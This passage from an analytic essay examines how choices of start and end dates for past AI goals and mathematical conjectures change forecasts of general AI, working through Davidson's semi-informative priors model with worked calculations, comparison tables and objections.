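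On an exponential curve, a conjecture's chance of being resolved in the next year is the same however long it has been open. A half-life of 117 years makes that chance 1 − 2<sup>−1/117</sup>, or about 0.6%. The fit omits the last point, at 750 years, because the share still open was zero there and the spreadsheet's function could not use a zero.

Bergal names several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the waits look too short, but they may also remember the hardest conjectures best, which would make the waits look too long. Very recent solutions are probably easier to remember as well, and there are few data points for the latter hundred years. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

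Hisano and Sornette also reported a figure of 100 years, from 144 conjectures of which 84 were still open, but their figure is a mean. The half-life of an exponential curve is 0.69 times its mean, so their half-life is about 69 years, much shorter than Bergal's 117. They suspected that their list was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve, and including those would shorten the estimate further.

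Their paper also contains a slip. An earlier estimate, based on only 18 solved problems, had given a 50% chance that someone would solve P versus NP, a famous question in computer science, by 2024. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%, which matches the chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when the problem was posed (1 − e<sup>−0.53</sup>). But the problem was still open when they were writing in 2012, as it is today. At the same rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was only 11% (1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>).

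A constant rate may no longer be a good assumption either. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. In November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, and volunteers from the Lean community confirmed the proof. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". If they are raising the rate at which conjectures are resolved, a curve fitted to data from before 2021 will overestimate how long today's open problems will stay open.

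Conjectures are much easier to date than AI goals because a proof either establishes the conjecture or doesn't. Nobody has to choose a human baseline or decide how many people must use the proof. The table by Kang and colleagues can therefore date the Heawood conjecture to 1890 and its proof to 1968 without defining what counts as success.

Even so, Hisano and Sornette could not find exact years for 16 of the roughly 160 conjectures on their list. A problem can also be solved gradually, which a single date doesn't show. Kang and colleagues date the proof of the Weil conjectures to 1973, but mathematicians had proved parts of them in the 1960s.

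### What happens when the rules are mixed

Someone compiling dates carelessly might use whichever ones are easiest to find for each goal. Every date in the next table has a source and a reasonable argument for it, yet the two medians differ by more than 50 years.

| Goal | Dates that shorten the wait | Years | Dates that lengthen it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Fredkin Prize to Deep Blue's match, 1980–1997 | 17 | Babbage to Rybka's rating, 1864–2006 | 142 |
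| New theorem | Prediction to four-colour theorem, 1957–1976 | 19 | Prediction to unit distance result, 1957–2026 | 69 |
| Olympiad | Grand Challenge to gold-medal score, 2019–2025 | 6 | Grand Challenge to perfect scores, 2019–2026 | 7 |
| Protein structure | First CASP to AlphaFold 2, 1994–2020 | 26 | Myoglobin to public release, 1958–2021 | 63 |
| Winograd schemas | Published test to 90% score, 2011–2019 | 8 | Winograd's thesis to latest parity date, 1972–2022 | 50 |
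| Driving | Google's project to Phoenix service, 2009–2020 | 11 | Futurama to crash study, 1939–2026 | 87 |
| **Median** | | **14** | | **66** |

The consistent rules gave medians between 39.5 and 58 years. Mixing rules widens that range to between 14 and 66. Someone could mix them without being dishonest, because company announcements tend to lead to recent starting dates and histories of ideas lead to old ones.

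### Where five years matter

A five-year error changes a 50-year duration by 10%, to 45 or 55 years, but it changes a seven-year duration to 2 or 12 years. If a forecaster roughly estimates the annual chance of success as one divided by the duration in years, the estimate is between 1.8% and 2.2% in the 50-year case and between 8% and 50% in the seven-year case.

The effect of uncertain dates on a whole set of durations depends on which statistic the forecaster uses. Adding five years to both the Olympiad and the Winograd schemas doesn't change the median time to demonstration, because they are still the two shortest durations, but it lowers the share of goals achieved within ten years from a third to zero. If the forecaster wants to know how often AI reaches goals quickly, most of the checking time is therefore best spent on the short durations.

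It also helps to count these durations in months. The IMO Grand Challenge opened on 7 September 2019, and *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced a gold-medal score on 21 July 2025. The gap is five years and ten months, so "six years" is close. But subtracting calendar years would also give six years for a goal set in December 2019 and achieved in January 2025, although it took little more than five. Accepting the silver-medal standard that Google DeepMind (2024) announced would shorten the Olympiad's duration by a year, about a sixth of the total.

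### Checks on whoever does the dating

The study of benchmark saturation by Akhtar and colleagues is a useful model because it also required many people to make judgements about published records. Twenty-three researchers filled in a form whose categories the team had defined beforehand. One person recorded the details of each benchmark, another reviewed them, and the team then checked that everyone had treated similar benchmarks alike. For durations, four checks matter most:

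1. **Fix the rules first.** The compiler publishes the wording of each goal and the dating rules before looking up any dates. If a rule turns out to be unworkable, the compiler changes it for every goal and explains why.
2. **Have two people date every goal independently.** This is stronger than a review, because a reviewer who sees the first answer may simply accept it. The two should also search for sources separately, since they will make the same mistake if both copy it from Wikipedia.
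3. **Publish the disagreements.** If discussion doesn't settle a date, the range should cover both answers. Readers also need to know how the compiler broke ties. To date beginner-level chess, for example, AI Impacts had to choose between two graphs without sources. It chose the one with the later date, partly to err on the side of a narrow human range, so readers can tell that the 49 years to superhuman play may be too short.
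4. **Show the result under every rule.** This includes the median with and without the unmet goals, as well as the medians for demonstration, parity and deployment.

Akhtar and colleagues' results are a good reason for the fourth check. When they changed the settings of their saturation index, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with rank correlations of 0.88 or more. But only 18% to 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five ranging from "very low" to "very high" saturation. Under a single setting, the categories would have looked far more certain than they were.

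## How the dating choices change a forecast of general AI

To turn a median duration into a forecast, a forecaster has to decide how much decades of failed attempts to build general AI should lower the odds for the next ten years. Tom Davidson's 2021 model, in the report for Open Philanthropy, calculates that reduction with a formula short enough to check by hand, so it is easy to see where each date enters the calculation.

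### Laplace's rule

The model builds on a puzzle from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, which is far too confident after three days. Laplace instead began by treating every possible daily chance of a sunrise as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. The chance of another sunrise is then 4 in 5 after three sunrises and 99 in 100 after 98.

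Each year since 1956 counts as a trial for general AI, and all 64 trials through 2020 failed. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives a 1 in 66 chance of achieving general AI in 2021, and about a 20% chance of achieving it by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. With no real trials on record, the rule counts only the imaginary ones. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year.

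### Choosing a first-trial probability

Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort. The forecaster also chooses the start year, what counts as a trial, and the number of imaginary, or "virtual", successes. With more virtual successes, the forecast falls more slowly after failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failed years lower the next year's chance to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson found the second change much too small and used one virtual success for most of the report.

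With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* failed years, is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is:

chance = *m* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300. After 64 failed years, the chance that the next 16 all fail too is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. This product simplifies to 363/379, so the chance of success is 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's figure.

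Under the formula, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* gives a 50% chance of success within *N* − 1 years. Choosing 1/300 therefore amounts to guessing, in 1956, that AGI had a 50% chance of taking more than 299 years.

The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the probability of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the model, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that figure is the chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would make the chance by 2036 about 15%.

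### How durations enter the model

Davidson settled on a first-trial probability of 1/300 after looking at four reference classes, and considered ambitious technologies the most informative. The 11 examples in that class have a median of 75 years, which would correspond to a probability of 1/76. Davidson used the list more loosely, making an optimistic estimate of 1/50, which gives AGI a 50% chance within 50 years of effort, and a conservative estimate of 1/300, which gives it a 25% chance within 100 years. The conservative estimate allows for the failed efforts missing from the list.

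For mathematical conjectures, Davidson used a yearly rate of about 1/170, which gives the 117-year half-life if it stays constant. But in Davidson's model the odds fall with each failed year, so a first-trial probability of 1/170 gives a median of 169 years. A median of 117 years requires a first-trial probability of 1/118, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 6.4% to 8.1%. A forecaster who starts from durations should match the median rather than the yearly rate.

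The other two classes gave only upper limits. Technology has rarely transformed work and society, which suggested a limit of 1/130. Davidson also worried that the same reasoning, applied to every ambitious technology now in development, would predict too many breakthroughs. This concern suggested a limit between 1/300 and 1/100.

### Changing only the start year

Davidson defines the start year as a time before which failure tells us very little about the chance of success afterwards. Besides 1956, the report considers 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. Another candidate is 1945, for the first digital computer. The year 1650 is roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, and 5000 BC stands for the age-old wish to automate work. The table gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2036,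 as seen from the end of 2020, for four first-trial probabilities:

| Start year | At 1/1000 | At 1/300 | At 1/100 | At 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| 1650 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 1945 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 11% |
| 1956 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 2000 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 12% | 19% |

The row for 5000 BC is misleading, as Davidson points out, because it counts a year in ancient Egypt as just as good a chance to build AGI as a year today. Davidson therefore gave early years less weight, according to population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 trials, and at 1/100 the chance by 2036 is 4% to 5%.

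Davidson concluded that the start year matters little when the first-trial probability is low. Moving the start from 2000 back to 1956 adds 44 failed years, which lowers the forecast probability a lot if the first-trial probability is 1 in 50, but very little if it is 1 in 1,000.

### Why the dating choices count twice

That conclusion assumes that the first-trial probability stays the same when the start year changes. But if it comes from past durations, it depends on dating choices too. This is easier to see if the formula uses the median of the past durations, *M*, which equals *N* − 1:

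chance = *m* ÷ (*M* + *n* + *m*)

Adding a year to the median has exactly the same effect on the forecast as adding a failed year for general AI. Davidson uses this equivalence in a footnote. Starting in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives the same forecast as starting in 1956 with 1/239, because the 139 trials before 1956 can count either as failures or as part of the expected difficulty.

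By the end of 2026, general AI will have gone 70 years without success since 1956, or 26 since 2000. The chances for the following ten years are:

| Median of past durations | From 1956 | From 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 years | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| 20 years | 10% | 18% |

If the median stays at 75 years, moving the start of general AI to 2000 raises the chance by only 2.5 percentage points. But the argument for 2000 is that general AI was not feasible earlier, and anyone who accepts that argument should also date past goals from when they became feasible. This can greatly shorten the time they took. For protein structure prediction, it would fall from 58 years to perhaps 18 or fewer. If dating every goal this way cut the median from 75 years to 20, the chance would nearly triple, from 6.5% to 18%, and the date by which general AI has a 50% chance of being achieved would move from 2171 to 2072.

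A median of 20 years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/21, and Davidson thought anything above 1/50 would be difficult to justify, partly because high values make the failures so far very surprising. By 2020, someone who started with a 20% suspicion that AGI is impossible, and otherwise used 1/20, should have been 52% sure that it is impossible. That figure falls to 34% if the calculation starts in 2000 instead of 1956, so the objection is weaker for a forecaster who dates everything from when it became feasible.

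Uncertainty about how long past goals took matters less when general AI has an early start date. For the six goals in the last section, carelessly mixing dating rules could produce a median of 14 years or 66. Counting from 1956, these medians give a 10.6% or 6.8% chance of general AI within ten years. Counting from 2000, they give 20% or 9.8%. The gap is smaller from 1956 because the 70 failed years are a large part of the total in both cases.

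The start year also limits the forecast chance of general AI within ten years. With a start year of 1956, that chance cannot exceed 10 ÷ (70 + 10), or 12.5%, however short the past durations are. With a start year of 2000, the limit is 28%.

### Using the same rule for past goals and general AI

The rule that dates the past goals must also date general AI. Otherwise the forecaster is comparing waits that began at different stages.

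Suppose the median time to achieve a set of past goals was 40 years from the start of research, but only five from the release of a benchmark. Suppose also that someone released a good test of general AI at the end of 2020.

| Past goals timed from | General AI timed from | Calculation | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of research | Start of research, 1956 | 10 ÷ (40 + 70 + 10) | 8.3% |
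| Benchmark | Start of research, 1956 | 10 ÷ (5 + 70 + 10) | 12% |
| Start of research | Benchmark, 2020 | 10 ÷ (40 + 6 + 10) | 18% |
| Benchmark | Benchmark, 2020 | 10 ÷ (5 + 6 + 10) | 48% |

The mistake in the second row is easy to make because benchmarks have convenient dates and AI is usually dated from 1956. In the model, a goal from a set with a median of five years has only a 7% chance of going 70 years without success. General AI therefore looks far harder than the other goals, but much of the difference comes from dating it from an earlier stage. Dating the past goals from the start of research too raises the chance of a 70-year wait to 36%.

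The fourth row uses one rule throughout, but its 48% also assumes that the test of general AI was released when models could already partly do it. Benchmark makers often wait until that point, so a release date is also evidence about how good the models are. If the test came out long before any system was close to passing, as CASP did for protein structure, five years is the wrong median. A system that passes the test may also still fall short of general AI.

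Very early dates can lead to the same mistake. According to Davidson, reviewers of the report suggested using the time between a technology's inception and its realisation, such as the century or so between Babbage and Turing for computers. Combining a 100-year median with a 1956 start gives a ten-year chance of 5.6%. But if Babbage's plans count as the inception of the computer, the philosophers of 1650 are a better match than the Dartmouth workshop for the inception of general AI. With a 1650 start, the chance is 2.1%, or somewhat more if earlier years get less weight.

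Davidson's 11 technologies are hard to match with any start date for general AI. The count of years for steam power starts with a working engine, and by that rule the count for general AI has not started. Leaving out the four technologies whose end date is mass use raises the ten-year chance only from 6.5% to 6.7%.

### Choosing an end point for general AI

The end dates must match too. For the six goals in the last section, the median time to a demonstration was about 41 years. Counting from 1956, that gives an 8.3% chance that someone will demonstrate general AI in the ten years to 2036. A forecaster who presents this as the chance of reliable everyday use has left out the time between a demonstration and reliable use. That gap was about a year for AlphaFold and has already lasted 30 years for new theorems. If it is one year for general AI, the chance of reliable use by 2036 is 7.5%. If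 it is ten years or more, the chance is practically zero, because nobody has demonstrated general AI yet.

People mean different things by "AGI", and the two Google DeepMind founders whose forecasts are often quoted describe different end points. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI in a December 2025 interview. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that Hassabis gave another definition in October 2026 and proposed an "Einstein Test" for it.

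| End point | What has to happen | Past end dates that match |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | An agent can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | Parity with a typical person |
| Legg's full AGI | AI covers the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies | Parity with the best people |
| Hassabis's AGI | AI has human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Parity, with the human baseline still to choose |
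| Hassabis's Einstein Test | A system trained only on what people knew in 1911 derives general relativity | Demonstration |
| Davidson's AGI | Programs can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | Parity with the best people, within a price limit |

The human baseline can matter as much as the start date. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human. A forecaster who measures how long machines took to beat the best people at past goals, and uses those times to predict minimal AGI, will place it too far in the future.

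Davidson acknowledged that the model is insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI, because the judgements behind its inputs are too rough to reflect them. With a 75-year median and a 1956 start, it gives 6.5% for both minimal and full AGI, although full AGI is clearly harder. A forecaster can correct for this by estimating the time between the two. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If 6.5% is the chance of minimal AGI by 2036, full AGI by then requires minimal AGI by 2030 (with a six-year gap) or 2033 (with a three-year gap), and the chance falls to between 2.7% and 4.6%. The choice of definition affects this forecast more than moving the start year from 1956 to 2000.

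### Objections to the model

A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* on the forum LessWrong objected that a "first trial" is not clear-cut, so giving it a probability makes no sense. The objection is serious under Laplace's rule, which gives a 91% chance of AGI in the first ten years if each trial lasts a year, 83% if it lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts a month.

Davidson replies by choosing the first-trial probability from a longer period, for example by assuming that AGI had a 10% chance of being achieved in its first 20 years. Each shorter trial then gets a smaller probability, so the forecast hardly changes. This resolves the worry about trial length, but not whether a year of research in 1960 was worth as much as a year today.

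Besides calendar years, Davidson used two other kinds of trial. The first is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. Publications suggested that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for US research as a whole, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary ones. This raises the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. The second kind of trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system, which raises the estimate to 15%. Davidson's overall figure of 8% is a weighted average of all three, with some weight on a start in 2000 and on AGI being impossible.

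Another objection is that AGI probably needs many separate advances, so it could not have arrived in the first few years. Davidson agreed, and suggested either starting the clock later or using a version of the model in which several independent parts must all succeed. If the chance of AGI within 100 years of effort stays at 25%, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100, because adding parts makes success less likely in the early decades and more likely later.

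This reply holds only if we don't know how many parts are left. In an appendix, Davidson gives each part a 50% chance of being solved in its first year. The chance of general AI by 2036 is then 20% if one part remains unsolved, but 0.8% if three do. Anyone who can name three unrelated unsolved problems therefore has good reason to forecast a chance well below the model's, though problems in AI are rarely that independent.

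Davidson also argued that a different mathematical framework would change the result by less than a factor of two if the forecaster's other beliefs stayed the same. Estimating the chance directly from the list of 11 technologies changes it much more. Six of them took more than 70 years, and two of those six were complete by year 80, which suggests a 33% chance for the next ten years instead of 6.5%. But the list contains only successes, and none took longer than 148 years, while the model gives a goal with a 75-year median a one in three chance of taking longer than 148 years. Adding failed efforts to the list would lower the 33%, which is also imprecise because it rests on only six cases.

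The most important objection is that the model leaves out what present AI systems can do. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives the dates as 2028 or 2029. With one virtual success and yearly trials, the model cannot produce such a forecast, whatever the past durations. A 1956 start gives at most a 4% chance of AGI within the next three years, and a 2000 start gives at most 10%. Hassabis may be wrong, but the model cannot show this because it counts only failed years.

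Davidson left this evidence out so that forecasters could add it afterwards. In 2021 it lowered the chances for the next few years. Davidson judged that AI was not close to human performance at tasks such as scientific research or running a company, and that assuming no AGI before the end of 2025 would cut the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. An AI model has since disproved the unit distance conjecture without a mathematician guiding it, so the evidence from research, at least, now raises the chances.

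The dating choices still matter when there is strong evidence about present systems. Suppose a forecaster thinks that today's AI abilities are ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. A starting probability of 6.5% then rises to 41%, and one of 18% rises to 68%. But a forecaster who has timed general AI from a recent benchmark has already counted some of this evidence, and should use a factor smaller than ten.
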